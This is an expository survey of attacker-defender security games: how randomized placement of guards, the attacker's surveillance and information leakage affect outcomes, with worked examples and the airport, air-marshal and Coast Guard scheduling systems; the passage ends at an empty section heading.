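# Reconnaissance and Secrecy of Defenses in Attacker-Defender Games

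## Attackers, defenders and what each can see

Attacker-defender games are mathematical models in which one side protects a set of targets and the other tries to hit an unprotected one. They belong to game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what someone else chooses. The police at Los Angeles International Airport and the US Federal Air Marshals Service have used such models to decide where to send people, and researchers also apply them to missile sites and computer networks. The defender nearly always has fewer guards than targets. It can make up for part of the shortage by choosing at random which targets to protect, as long as the attacker does not learn which ones were chosen.

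Suppose a defender has four guards for ten equally valuable targets and chooses which four to guard uniformly at random. An attacker strikes once and succeeds only if the target has no guard. If the attacker cannot see where the guards are, it succeeds 60% of the time, whichever target it chooses. If it can see them, it strikes one of the six open targets and always succeeds. The gain from randomization is how much better the defender does when the attacker knows only the odds than when it sees where the guards are. Here the gain is 40 percentage points, because the guards stop 40% of attacks in the first case and none in the second.

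Neither side can improve on the 60% with a better strategy. Each of the four guards stands at one target, so the probabilities of finding a guard at each of the ten targets add up to four, and at least one target has a probability of 0.4 or less. An attacker that knows these probabilities strikes there and succeeds at least 60% of the time, so the defender gains nothing by favoring some targets over others. An attacker that knows nothing about the defense can still succeed 60% of the time by picking a target at random, because six of the ten are always unguarded.

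With *n* targets and *k* guards (*k* smaller than *n*), the attacker's chance of success is 1 − *k*/*n* if it sees nothing and 1 if it sees everything, so seeing the guards raises its chance by *k*/*n*. This increase is larger when the defender has more guards. For example, nine guards on ten targets stop 90% of blind attacks, but none if the attacker can see which target is unguarded.

### The basic terms

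The placement is where the defenses are at the time of the attack. In the example, four guards can stand at ten targets in 210 ways, each of which is a possible placement. The distribution is the set of probabilities with which the defender chooses among the placements. Game theorists call the distribution a mixed strategy and a single placement a pure strategy. A target's coverage probability is the chance that it has a defense under the distribution, which is 0.4 for every target in the example. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, give a case with unequal coverage. A defender with three targets protects the first and second with probability one half, and otherwise the second and third, so the coverage probabilities are 0.5, 1 and 0.5.

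Two distributions can have the same coverage probabilities but differ in how much an attacker learns from observing one target. If the ten targets form a ring and the four guards always stand side by side, starting from a point drawn at random, every target still has a guard 40% of the time. But an attacker that finds a guard at one target knows that the target directly across the ring is open. It could not have known that if the defender had drawn from all 210 placements.

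In a security game, a defender assigns a limited number of resources to targets and an attacker picks a target. A resource may be a police dog, an air marshal or a sensor. In the definition that Korzhyk and colleagues use, the only condition on the payoffs is that covering a target makes an attack on it better for the defender and worse for the attacker. The game need not be zero-sum, so one side's gain need not equal the other's loss. The example with the guards is zero-sum if both sides put the same value on a successful attack. In practice they may value it differently, because the propaganda value of a target or the cost of mounting the attack can matter a good deal to the attacker and very little to the defender.

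A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own. In the example, the defender draws from all 210 placements with equal probability and the attacker picks a target at random. If the attacker favored one target, the defender would do better to keep a guard there. Nash equilibrium suits contests in which both sides move without seeing what the other has done. In a Stackelberg game, the defender commits to a strategy first and the attacker responds after observing it. In most of the security literature the attacker observes the distribution, but *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also studies an attacker that observes the placement itself. In zero-sum games the Nash solution and the usual Stackelberg solution give the same answer, so in the example an attacker that knows the distribution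 does no better than one that knows nothing.

### Colonel Blotto and the trouble with fixed plans

The case for randomizing is about as old as game theory. The French mathematician Émile Borel published the first version of what became the Colonel Blotto game in 1921. Young (1978), in *A Tactical Lobbying Game*, describes it as the problem of defending three points against an equally strong aggressor. In the general game, two sides simultaneously divide fixed budgets over several battlefields without seeing each other's division. The side that sends more to a battlefield wins it, and each tries to win as many as it can.

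Blotto and his enemy each have six units to divide among three battlefields. If Blotto spreads his evenly, 2-2-2, the enemy can answer with 3-3-0 and win two of the three fields. But 3-3-0 loses to 4-1-1, which in turn loses to 2-2-2. The enemy has a winning answer to every allocation, because Blotto's strongest field always holds at least two of his units, leaving at most four for the other two fields. The enemy can win both of those by sending one more unit than Blotto to each, which takes at most six units.

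An enemy that can see Blotto's allocation therefore always wins, but if the enemy can't see it, Blotto can break even on average, because the two sides have equal forces and identical options. Gross and Wagner (1950), in *A Continuous Colonel Blotto Game*, a memorandum for the US Air Force's Project RAND, worked out how he should randomize his allocation when he can split his forces as finely as he likes. For three hills, Blotto builds a triangle whose sides are proportional to the hills' values and sets a hemisphere on its inscribed circle. He picks a random point on the hemisphere's surface, drops it straight down into the triangle, and divides his forces according to where it lands. If the hills are worth the same, each is equally likely to receive any amount from zero to two thirds of his force. If one hill is worth at least as much as the other two together, Blotto doesn't need to randomize,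 and their solution has him send everything to that hill.

Lin and colleagues give a small security game with the same kind of chase. Two routes lead to two targets, and the defender has one perfect sensor. The defender gains 1 for each intrusion it detects and loses 1 for each it misses. The attacker gains 3 for each intrusion that gets through and loses 1 for each that is caught. If the sensor is on one route, the attacker takes the other, and the defender would then do better to move the sensor there, so no fixed placement is stable. If the attacker can see the sensor, the defender gets −1 at best. If the defender chooses the route by coin toss and hides the result, the attacker gains by trying both targets. One intrusion is caught and the other gets through, so the defender gets 0.

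Randomizing helps the defender only if the attacker has to respond to the distribution of placements instead of the current draw. If the attacker sees each draw before moving, the defender's expected result is an average of the results from the individual placements, which cannot be better than the best of them. The defender would do at least as well by always using the best placement.

### How much the attacker knows

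Whether the attacker is in that position varies widely by setting. At one extreme, the attacker knows nothing about the defender's choice. Korzhyk and colleagues mention attackers that prefer not to spend resources on information, especially where the defenses are hard to observe, as with undercover officers. According to *The Mysteries of Security Games* (2016), researchers studying computer networks usually model the contest between a system's protector and malware as a game in which both sides move at once.

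In the standard security game, the attacker knows the probability of each possible placement of the defender's resources, but not which placement will be used. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) gives the usual reasoning. The attacker can watch the defender for a long time before acting, so the defender gains a reputation for choosing placements with certain probabilities. The attacker can't see the placement itself because it must plan its attack before the defender draws one. The airport and air-marshal systems rely on this assumption, as does more recent work such as *Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* (2025), in which defense drones cover points in a city with set probabilities.

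However, the attacker has to estimate the distribution from samples of past placements. An, Kempe and colleagues model an attacker that gets a limited number of samples in *Security Games with Limited Surveillance*. In their example, the attacker might drive around the entrances to the Los Angeles airport on each of 20 days, note which ones have checkpoints, and strike a week later. Twenty days give only a rough estimate, so this attacker knows less than the one in the standard model. More days would improve the estimate, but each one delays the attack and adds to the risk of detection.

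Some attackers also learn part of the current placement, which is called leakage. A look is a single observation that tells the attacker whether one target currently has a defense. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2015) suggest in *Security Games with Information Leakage* that an attacker might notice a target's protection while approaching it, or learn about it from an insider. They point out that most Stackelberg security models, including those behind the deployed systems they cite, leave out this possibility.

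At one extreme, the attacker sees the defender's whole allocation across locations before choosing which one to attack. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2005) studies this case. The assumption is reasonable for concrete barriers but poor for plainclothes police.

The example with ten targets and four guards gives a number for each of these cases, if the defender draws afresh from all 210 placements every time:

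| What the attacker knows | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% |
| The distribution | 60% |
| Samples of past placements | 60% |
| One look at the current placement | about 87% |
| The whole current placement | 100% |

In this example, the attacker learns nothing useful from months of watching, because every target has the same odds of being guarded and each day's draw is independent of earlier ones. Seeing the current placement once would gain the attacker 27 points. In practice, past observations can also help an attacker when targets differ in value or guards fall into habits.

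### What each side may not know about the other

An attacker may not know how many resources the defender has. In *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games*, Guo, An and colleagues study a defender that can disguise some of its resources, for instance by taking officers out of uniform. In the example, an attacker that cannot tell whether there are four guards or eight does not know whether its chance of success is 60% or 20%. If the targets are equal, this doesn't affect where it should strike, but it may well determine whether it strikes at all.

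The attacker may also not know how vulnerable each target is. The example assumes that an open target always falls and a guarded one never does, but real sites vary in vulnerability, and the defender usually knows more about their weaknesses than outsiders do. Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, analyzes the dilemma this creates for the defender. Spending more on a weak site reduces the loss if the attacker goes there, but it may also reveal that the site is weak.

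The defender also lacks information. In *Choosing What to Protect*, it does not know which locations the attacker prefers. Korzhyk and colleagues point out that a defender often cannot tell how much the attacker can observe, which may be the more awkward problem. The defender must then choose a distribution without knowing which row of the table applies.

### Cheaper and faster observation

The standard model assumes that surveillance is slow and expensive. An and colleagues assume that an attack takes so much preparation that nobody can observe a placement and strike immediately. Xu and colleagues let information leak about only one target, because real-time surveillance is costly. These assumptions already look weaker on the battlefield than they did. In *General Lotto Games with Scouts*, Brethouwer, van Ginkel and Lindelauf (2024) study a problem from the Dutch Ministry of Defence in which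 a scouting drone spots enemy troops on their way to a field. They add that the large-scale use of surveillance drones in Ukraine has since made troop movements far easier to see.

AI systems have a similar effect on networks and institutions, because a program can examine many machines or documents at once and act on what it finds without waiting for a human analyst. Speed may matter even more than cost. If a defender draws a new random placement every morning, an attacker that needs a week between looking and striking can plan only around the probability of each placement, while one that needs an hour can act on the placement it sees that day.

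## When the attacker knows the probabilities but not the placement

An attacker that knew the odds gained nothing in the example with ten equal targets, and the same is true when the targets are unequal. This follows from the minimax theorem, which the mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928 for every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of options. If the defender has to announce its distribution before the attacker picks a target, it will choose the distribution that minimizes its expected loss against the attacker's best reply. That minimum is called *V*. If the attacker instead has to announce how likely it is to strike each target, it will choose the probabilities that maximize the expected loss against the defender's best reply. Von Neumann proved that the expected loss is *V* in both cases, so neither side is worse off for announcing its probabilities first.

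An attacker can therefore guarantee itself *V* without knowing the defender's distribution. If the defender randomizes optimally, it can publish its probabilities and the attacker still can't get more than *V*.

### Two targets and one guard

Suppose a defender has one guard for two targets. An attacker that strikes an unguarded target gains 3 at the first or 1 at the second, and the defender loses the same amount. Neither side gains or loses from an attack on a guarded target. If the guard stands at the first target with probability *p*, an attack there yields 3(1 − *p*) on average. An attack on the second target yields *p* on average, because that target is open whenever the guard is at the first. Both attacks yield 0.75 when *p* is 3/4. With any other *p*, one of the targets yields more than 0.75, and an attacker that knows *p* will strike it.

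The attacker can secure the same expected payoff of 0.75 without knowing where the guard is by striking the first target, worth 3, with probability 1/4 and the second, worth 1, with probability 3/4. If the guard is at the first target, the attacker gains 1 with probability 3/4. If the guard is at the second, the attacker gains 3 with probability 1/4.

| Chance that the guard is at the first target | Expected loss if the attacker knows only the distribution | Expected loss if the attacker sees the placement |
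|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3/4 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Against an attacker that sees the guard, the defender does best by guarding the first target every day and losing 1. The gain from randomization is 0.25, the difference between 1 and 0.75. But a defender that sticks to 3/4 and 1/4, not realizing that the attacker can see the guard, loses 1.5, which is twice what it expects and more than the 1 it would lose by never moving the guard from the first target.

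The theorem applies only to the best distribution. A defender that tosses a coin loses 1 on average to an attacker that also picks a target by coin toss, and 1.5 once the attacker learns the defender's probabilities. That defender benefits from keeping its distribution secret, but would benefit more from improving it.

### A public method and a secret draw

Cryptographers have a similar rule. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy gets hold of the system, so that only the key has to be secret. In a security game, the distribution corresponds to the system and the placement to the key. In both cases, programmers, schedulers and officers all have to know the method, so it will probably get out sooner or later, and changing the key or placement is much easier than replacing the method.

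The comparison with a cipher key is limited because a modern key has too many possible values to guess, while the guard in the example has two possible positions. Keeping the position secret therefore lowers the defender's loss only from 1 to 0.75. A guard is also easier to observe than a key stored on a chip, because the guard has to stand at the target.

### Computing the coverage probabilities

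With more targets, finding the best distribution becomes a linear program, a type of optimization problem that standard software solves quickly. Let there be *n* targets and *k* guards, each of whom can cover any one target. Write *c*ᵢ for the coverage probability of target *i*, *A*ᵢ for the attacker's payoff if it strikes the target when guarded, and *B*ᵢ for its payoff if it strikes the target when open. The defender chooses the coverage probabilities so as to make *V* as small as possible, subject to:

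- *c*ᵢ*A*ᵢ + (1 − *c*ᵢ)*B*ᵢ ≤ *V* for every target *i*
- *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ ≤ *k*
- 0 ≤ *c*ᵢ ≤ 1 for every target *i*

The first condition keeps the attacker's average payoff from each target at *V* or less. The second limits the defender to the guards it has. Korzhyk and colleagues give a formula for the solution, which holds if no target is worth exactly *V* to the attacker when guarded: *c*ᵢ = (*B*ᵢ − *V*)/(*B*ᵢ − *A*ᵢ) for every target with *B*ᵢ ≥ *V*, and *c*ᵢ = 0 for the rest.

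If a successful attack on target *i* is worth *v*ᵢ and a failed one is worth nothing, the coverage probability is 1 − *V*/*v*ᵢ. The probabilities must add up to *k*, which gives *V* = (*m* − *k*)/(1/*v*₁ + … + 1/*v*ₘ), where the sum runs over the *m* targets that get any cover. For targets worth 3 and 1 and a single guard, *V* is 1/(1/3 + 1), or 0.75. For ten targets worth 1 and four guards, it is 6/10, the 60% from the first example. If the defender in the two-target example also had a third target worth 0.5, it should never guard that target, because the attacker can get 0.75 elsewhere.

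The program needs one unknown per target instead of one per placement. With ten guards and a hundred targets, there are about 17 trillion placements but only a hundred coverage probabilities. Jain, Tsai and colleagues (2010) explain in *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* that this works because the result of an attack depends only on whether the attacked target is covered, not on where the other guards are.

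If the game is not zero-sum, the defender also cares which of several equally attractive targets the attacker picks. The usual method is then to solve one linear program for each target. Each program finds the distribution that is best for the defender among those that make that target the attacker's best choice, and the defender uses the best of the *n* answers. This relies on the attacker breaking ties in the defender's favor, which the defender can usually bring about by shifting its probabilities very slightly.

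### Whether the defender needs to know that it is watched

Von Neumann's theorem covers only zero-sum games. In other games, the best distribution to commit to when the attacker observes it can differ from the best one when the attacker doesn't. A defender that can't tell which kind of attacker it faces may therefore not know which distribution to use.

Korzhyk and colleagues show that this problem disappears in many security games. They first consider an attacker who isn't watching the defender. If the attacker's probabilities are fixed, the defender's choice between two distributions depends only on how often the attacker strikes each target and how much difference a guard makes there. Rescaling the attack probabilities turns the defender's problem into that of a zero-sum game in which the defender wants only to minimize the attacker's payoff. So whatever the defender's own payoffs are,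 its Nash distributions are the ones that minimize the attacker's best payoff, and the linear program above finds them. If there are several, the defender can pick any of them, because each forms an equilibrium with any of the attacker's equilibrium strategies.

A defender can commit to a Stackelberg distribution without knowing whether the attacker is watching, provided that the attacker strikes only one target and the defender's schedules meet one condition. A schedule is a set of targets that one resource can cover together, such as the flights on an air marshal's tour. If a resource can cover a set of targets, it must also be able to cover any subset of them. When both requirements hold, every Stackelberg distribution is also a Nash distribution.

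The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the best distribution to commit to left the attacker with more than the minimum. The defender could instead start from a distribution that achieves the minimum and reduce the cover on the targets the attacker had preferred, just enough that it still prefers them. Those targets would still have more cover than in the original distribution, so the defender would be better off, and the original can't have been the best. The proof needs the condition because the defender can reduce cover on chosen targets only if its guards may skip part of a round.

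Checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles airport satisfy the condition, because each covers one place at a time. Air marshals don't, because they have to fly complete tours. A marshal could in principle travel one leg as an ordinary passenger, but would have to commit to not intervening in a hijacking on that leg, and the attacker would have to believe that commitment.

Korzhyk and colleagues give an example in which the defender does worse when the attacker doesn't know the probabilities. One guard must cover either targets 1 and 2 together or targets 3 and 4 together. The attacker has no interest in 3 and 4, and the defender would much rather see an attack on 1 than on 2. If the attacker knows the probabilities, the defender should send the guard to 3 and 4 half the time, because more cover on the first pair would drive the attacker from target 1 to target 2. The defender then gets 9.5.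 If the attacker doesn't know the probabilities, leaving the first pair uncovered can't influence its choice, so the defender does better to cover that pair. The attacker can work this out and strikes target 2, and the defender gets −2.

To see how common such cases are, they generated 1,000 random games with ten targets for each combination of settings. With a single attack and schedules of two or three targets that the guards could not shorten, the Stackelberg distribution failed to be a Nash distribution in fewer than 6% of games. The failures disappeared as the number of available schedules grew. This is encouraging for the air marshals, who have a great many possible tours, most of them two flights long. However, the payoffs were random, and failures may be more common with the payoffs of real targets.

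The result fails much more often if the attacker can strike several targets at once. Failures were frequent with two or three attacks across a wide range of settings, even when each guard could cover any single target. One of the paper's examples has three targets, one guard and two attacks. If the first target is attacked, the defender loses 11 without a guard there and 10 with one, so guarding it barely reduces the loss. If either of the other targets is attacked, the defender loses 3 without a guard there and nothing with one. When the attacker can see the probabilities, the defender covers the first target two thirds of the time, only to deter attacks on it. Both attacks then go to the other two targets, and the defender expects to lose 5 in total. When the attacker can't see the probabilities, the defender is tempted to move the guard to the targets under attack. The attacker expects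 this and strikes the unguarded first target, and the expected loss is 12.5.

With a single attack, this temptation is self-correcting, because if the attacker always went to the first target, the defender would want its guard there too. With a second attack, the defender has a better use for the guard than protecting the first target. In the example with ten equal targets, equal coverage is still the right answer however many targets the attacker strikes.

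### A defender that is unsure

Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr (2011), in *Solving Stackelberg Games with Uncertain Observability*, model the games where the two answers differ by assuming that the attacker observes the distribution with some probability and otherwise observes nothing. The defender knows this probability but has to choose its distribution without knowing whether the attacker will observe it. If the same distribution is right in both cases, it is also right for every probability in between. If not, the right distribution for a probability in between may differ from the right one in either case.

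In some games the defender has to randomize over distributions. One example is an abstract game in which the leader, who plays the defender's role, chooses between two actions. The follower has two bold replies, each of which pays off only if it is fairly sure what the leader will do, and two cautious ones. The leader gets 9 or 10 from a bold reply and at most 1 from a cautious one. If the follower can't observe anything, the leader tosses a coin, the follower is cautious, and the leader gets 0.5 on average. If the follower is certain to observe the leader's distribution, the leader commits to one action with probability 8/9, the follower is bold, and the leader gets about 9.1. If the follower observes the distribution with probability 0.99, the leader should toss a coin to decide which action to favor, and then take that action with probability 8/9. The follower then learns which action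 is favored if it observes the distribution, and otherwise still faces even odds.

Their algorithm starts with a few distributions, finds an equilibrium among them, adds the leader's best reply to the follower's strategy, and repeats until nothing improves. On random games with 15 actions a side, it took only a few rounds and very rarely had to mix distributions. The leader generally did better as the probability of observation went up, because these games were not zero-sum and commitment could help the leader. The model's obvious weakness is that somebody has to supply the probability of observation. The three authors admit this and leave open what to do if the defender can influence that probability.

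In all of these results, "observing" means learning the defender's probabilities. The defender may be able to ignore whether an attacker has learned them, but it still has to consider whether an attacker can see where the guards are.

### ARMOR, IRIS and PROTECT

The first of the deployed systems, ARMOR, has helped the Los Angeles airport police schedule vehicle checkpoints since August 2007 and bomb-sniffing dogs since that November. *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) reports that before then, the police staffed a single checkpoint all day and rotated it in a fixed order. Anyone who wrote down the order could predict the next checkpoint's location.

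ARMOR's users enter how many checkpoints or dog teams they have. The software combines that number with experts' estimates of what an attack on each road or terminal would be worth to each side, solves the game, and draws a schedule from the resulting probabilities. It also allows for several types of attacker, from amateurs to well-funded groups. Officers can overrule the schedule, and the program warns them if their changes spoil the randomization. In *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, Pita, Jain and colleagues make the usual assumption that attackers watch the schedules before choosing a plan.

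IRIS does a similar job for the Federal Air Marshal Service, which began using it on a limited scale in October 2009 to assign marshals to international flights. The main difficulty was size. A test on one week's data had 2,571 valid flights with four payoffs each, so users would have had to enter 10,284 numbers. Jain and colleagues had users score general attributes of flights instead, which took 114 entries.

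The surveillance assumption is harder to defend for IRIS than for ARMOR. ARMOR's checkpoints are in plain view, but the air marshals IRIS schedules travel undercover, and it isn't obvious how an attacker would work out the probability that one is on a particular flight. This may matter little, because the Stackelberg and Nash answers rarely differed in the experiments. Insiders who could leak the current roster are a bigger worry. Jain and colleagues mention that both agencies were concerned about insiders, but the model doesn't include such leaks.

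The Coast Guard has used the PROTECT software to plan boat patrols in the port of Boston since April 2011. *PROTECT* (An, Shieh and colleagues, 2012) again assumes that the attacker learns the distribution through surveillance, and treats the game as zero-sum for simplicity. On many patrol routes, the boats visit the same areas and do the same things there in a different order. The software treats these routes as one option when it solves the game, then picks among them at random to make the boats harder to predict.

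PROTECT also drops the assumption that the attacker always picks the best target. It uses a quantal response model, in which the attacker makes mistakes, but large ones less often than small ones. The probability of an attack on target *i* is proportional to *e* raised to the power λ*U*ᵢ, where *U*ᵢ is the attacker's expected payoff there. If λ is zero, the attacker picks at random, and as λ grows, the probability of picking the best target approaches one. After consulting Coast Guard experts, the designers considered values from 0.5 to 4 and chose 1.5.

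This gives up part of the minimax guarantee. In the example with targets worth 3 and 1, the best reply to an attacker with λ = 1.5 is to guard the first target about 84% of the time instead of 75%, which lowers the expected loss from 0.75 to about 0.71. But if the attacker makes no mistakes, it strikes the second target and the loss rises to 0.84. In simulations with Boston data, PROTECT's schedule did better than the minimax one over the range of λ that the designers thought realistic. That advantage depends on the attacker making mistakes, because the minimax schedule must do better against a perfect attacker.

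### What the evaluations can show

Most of the evidence comes from the teams that built the systems, and much of it is calculated from the same models that produced the schedules. For example, Taylor and colleagues report that three dog teams scheduled by ARMOR achieve more than six scheduled uniformly at random. This result assumes that the experts' payoff estimates are right and that the attacker behaves as the model predicts.

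Laboratory experiments test the second assumption. In a game about pirates guarding treasure, people playing the attacker for money did worse against ARMOR's schedules than against uniformly random ones, whether they saw none, some or all of the defender's strategy. Pita and co-authors (2010) ran a larger series with 218 people and 2,960 games under four levels of observation. The defender did significantly better than with existing methods when its strategy allowed for people's errors and their tendency to assume that all options are about equally likely. The standard model therefore seems to be a safe starting point but not the best description of human attackers. Students or volunteers may also behave differently from terrorists.

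Field evidence is thinner. In January 2009, seven stops at ARMOR's checkpoints turned up firearms, including 16 handguns in one car, and led to five arrests. Taylor and colleagues call this encouraging but inconclusive. Even that seems generous, since nobody knows how many guns the old rotation would have found or whether any of the owners meant to attack the airport. In Boston, An and colleagues compared patrols before and after PROTECT. Earlier patrols had a weekly pattern, with a lull on one day and a peak on another, and did not cover the more valuable areas steadily. Both problems disappeared after PROTECT was introduced. A Coast Guard team playing terrorists judged that deterrence had improved, and crews began to report illicit activity where none had been documented before. However, the crews also got better guidance on how to patrol at the same time, so the improvement can't all be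 attributed to the software.

A proper test would switch a system on and off at random and count the attacks. Taylor and colleagues consider this impractical at best and unethical at worst, and attacks are too rare for such a test anyway. Deterrence may be the largest benefit, but nobody can observe the attacks that it prevents. Taylor and colleagues also report that experts saw ARMOR's coverage on local television and in *Newsweek* as an advantage, since an attacker who knows about the system is no better off, which fits Kerckhoffs's principle. The police were more guarded about the details, keeping the payoff formulas confidential and running the software on computers with no network connection.

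Publishing the odds is safe only if the guards keep to them. *Risk-Averse Strategies for Security Games with Execution and Observational Uncertainty* shows that earlier methods perform poorly when patrols depart from the plan or when the attacker's observations are noisy. In the example with two targets, the best distribution makes both equally attractive, so any shortfall in coverage at one raises the expected loss. If other duties call the guard away from the first target and its real coverage is 65% instead of 75%, an attacker that has watched the guard's actual behavior will strike there. The expected loss is then at least 1.05, which is more than if the guard had stayed at the first target every day.

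## Learning the probabilities by watching, and exploiting poor randomness

An attacker gains little by estimating the defender's probabilities from past placements if the game is zero-sum and the defender randomizes optimally. Watching helps the attacker much more if the defender's choices follow a pattern.

### How an attacker learns from past placements

In the limited-surveillance model of An and colleagues, the attacker starts with a belief about the defender's probability distribution over guard placements. It observes where all the guards were on a fixed number of past occasions, updates its belief and attacks the target that now looks best. In the simplest version, the attacker initially treats every possible distribution as equally likely. After seeing a particular placement *s* times in *t* observations, it estimates that placement's probability as (*s* + 1)/(*t* + *N*), where *N*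 is the number of possible placements.

With one guard and two targets, *N* is 2. An attacker that has seen the guard once, at the first target, estimates a 2/3 chance that the guard will be there next time. After seeing the guard there on ten days out of ten, it estimates 11/12. The estimate never reaches 1, so the attacker never rules out a placement just because it hasn't seen it yet. An attacker that starts with firmer beliefs needs more observations to change them.

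An and colleagues assume that the defender knows the attacker's initial belief and how many observations the attacker will make. The defender can then work out which target the attacker will strike after each possible series of observations, and choose its distribution accordingly.

Their main example has one guard and two targets, worth 1 and 0.99 to the attacker. Suppose the guard stands at the first target with probability *x*. An attacker that makes one observation strikes the target where it did not see the guard. With probability *x* it saw the guard at the first target, so it strikes the second, which is unguarded with probability *x* on the day of the attack. With probability 1 − *x* it saw the guard at the second target, so it strikes the first, which is unguarded with probability 1 − *x*. The expected loss is 0.99*x*² + (1 − *x*)², which the defender can reduce to 0.497 by choosing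 an *x* just above one half.

An attacker that makes two observations may see the guard once at each target. Both targets then look equally well guarded, and the attacker strikes the first because it is worth slightly more. The defender can take advantage of this by keeping the guard at the first target about 61% of the time, which brings the expected loss down to 0.469. The second observation has therefore made the attacker worse off. The same calculation for other numbers of observations gives the following results:

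| What the attacker has observed | Best probability of guarding the first target | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 |
| One placement | 0.50 | 0.497 |
| Two placements | 0.61 | 0.469 |
| Three placements | 0.50 | 0.497 |
| The distribution itself | 0.50 | 0.497 |

An attacker with no observations does worst because it always strikes the first target, and the defender knows this. If the attacker randomized its choice, it could secure 0.497 without watching, since *V* in this game is 1/(1 + 1/0.99). The defender can get its loss below 0.497 only because the attacker in this model follows a predictable rule.

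Relying on that rule is also risky for the defender. If it prepares for two observations and the attacker makes only one, the expected loss is 0.52. If the attacker instead knows the probabilities, it strikes the second target and the loss is 0.60. A defender using the standard distribution would lose 0.497 in both cases.

Another of their examples has one guard and three targets, worth 1.3, 1.3 and 1. An attacker that makes two observations strikes the third target if it has seen the guard once at each of the other two, so the defender guards the third target about 16% of the time. An attacker that makes three observations never strikes the third target, whatever it sees, so the defender can leave that target open and divide the guard's time equally between the other two. This lowers the expected loss from about 0.78 to 0.65. But an attacker that realized what the defender was doing would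 strike the third target and gain 1 every time.

In experiments on random games with payoffs between −100 and 100, a defender that planned for the number of observations the attacker would make scored higher than with the standard Stackelberg distribution, by 49 points when the attacker made one observation and 26 points when it made ten. Tests with payoffs from the Los Angeles airport, for one dog team and eight terminals, gave similar results. However, the random games were not zero-sum, and the attacker's default initial belief carried as much weight as 55 observations, so even ten observations barely changed that belief. The defender would gain less against attackers that learn faster.

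A defender that has to guess how many observations the attacker will make should guess high. In the same experiments, the defender lost 21 points by preparing for ten observations when the attacker made one, and 41 points by preparing for one when the attacker made ten.

### When to stop watching

A real attacker can strike as soon as it has seen enough, rather than fixing the number of observations in advance. *Security Games with Surveillance Cost and Optimal Timing of Attack Execution*, by An, Brown and colleagues, gives each observation a fixed cost λ to reflect the delay and the risk of arrest. After every observation, the attacker strikes unless it expects to do better, net of the cost, by watching at least once more.

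The attacker must eventually stop observing because each observation changes its estimate less than the one before, while the cost per observation stays the same. Let *M* be the largest difference, over all targets, between the attacker's payoffs from a successful and a failed attack. If the attacker starts by treating all distributions as equally likely, it will make at most *M*/λ − *N* observations. In the example with targets worth 1 and 0.99, this limit is 98 observations at a cost of 0.01 each, and 998 at a cost of 0.001. The attacker may well stop much sooner.

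In tests on random games with five targets and one guard, a defender that allowed for the attacker's decision about when to stop observing did better than one that assumed a fixed number of observations, and much better than one that assumed full knowledge. It still did better when it moderately overestimated the cost of observation. In zero-sum games with costly observation, its best distribution put much more cover on the most valuable target than the standard one does. The two distributions grew more alike as observation became less costly, so a defender loses most of the reason to prepare a special defense when the attacker can observe at little cost.

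### The cost of assuming a fully informed attacker

Preparing for a particular level of surveillance takes knowledge that most defenders don't have. Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia, in *Lazy Defenders Are Almost Optimal Against Diligent Attackers*, therefore ask how much a defender loses by preparing instead for an attacker that knows the distribution. In their notation, which differs from that of the earlier formulas, *m* is the number of guards or other resources, *d* is the largest number of targets that one resource can cover at once, and *k* is the number of observations. They scale all payoffs to between −1 and 1 and assume that the attacker treats the frequencies it has seen as the true probabilities.

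In a zero-sum game, the defender forgoes at most

2√(ln(*mdk* + 1)/*k*) + 2/(*mdk* + 1),

which shrinks roughly in proportion to √(ln(*mdk*)/*k*) as the observations accumulate. The number of targets doesn't appear in the formula. In *k* observations, the attacker sees guards at no more than *mdk* different targets. Among the *mdk* + 1 most valuable targets, there is therefore at least one where it has never seen a guard, and it has no reason to strike anything less valuable. The rest of the proof limits how far the attacker's estimates for those targets are likely to be from the truth, because the defender can do better than its guaranteed value only if the attacker overestimates how open its chosen target is.

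| Observations | Four guards, one target each | Ten guards, ten targets each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| 10,000 | 0.065 | 0.074 |

Since the scale is two units wide, the bound for four guards after 100 observations is about a quarter of the full range, which is a weak guarantee. After 10,000 observations it is about 3%. An attacker who sees one placement a day would need 27 years to make that many observations, but one watching a computer network that changes its defenses every minute would need a week. Watching more often than the defender redraws doesn't help, because the attacker sees the same placement again.

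The bound covers the worst possible game, and the defender often forgoes much less. Blum and colleagues also construct games in which the defender forgoes about 0.16/√*k*, or 0.016 after 100 observations. For four guards, the worst case after 100 observations therefore lies between 0.016 and 0.49.

The standard distribution can be much worse than the defender's best option when the defender has many guards and the attacker makes very few observations. Suppose ten guards protect a thousand targets, twenty of which are worth very slightly more than the rest, and the attacker makes three observations. The standard distribution spreads the guards almost evenly and catches the attacker about 1% of the time. The defender could instead keep its guards among the twenty better targets and rotate between six placements, chosen so that any three of them leave at least one of the twenty unguarded. The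 attacker would then strike one of the twenty where it had never seen a guard, and find one there half the time. This works only against a naive attacker, because one that noticed the guards staying among the same twenty targets would strike elsewhere and always succeed.

The bound also fails if the game isn't zero-sum. In one example, a single guard protects two targets that are equally attractive to the attacker. The defender gains 1 if it catches the attacker at the first target, loses 1 if the attacker succeeds at the second, and gets 0 otherwise. The standard distribution guards each target half the time, which would give the defender 0.5 if the attacker broke the tie in favor of the first. But an attacker working from a sample rarely sees an exact tie. Which target looks less guarded is then random, and the defender gets 0 on average. If the defender guarded the second target slightly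 more often, but by enough for the attacker to notice in its sample, the attacker would nearly always choose the first and the defender would get close to 0.5.

In zero-sum games, a defender can get more than its guaranteed value when the attacker's surveillance is limited, though this advantage tends to disappear as the attacker watches more. However long the attacker watches, a defender that uses the best distribution still gets at least the guaranteed value, as long as it draws each placement independently and with the intended probabilities.

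### How people use what they see

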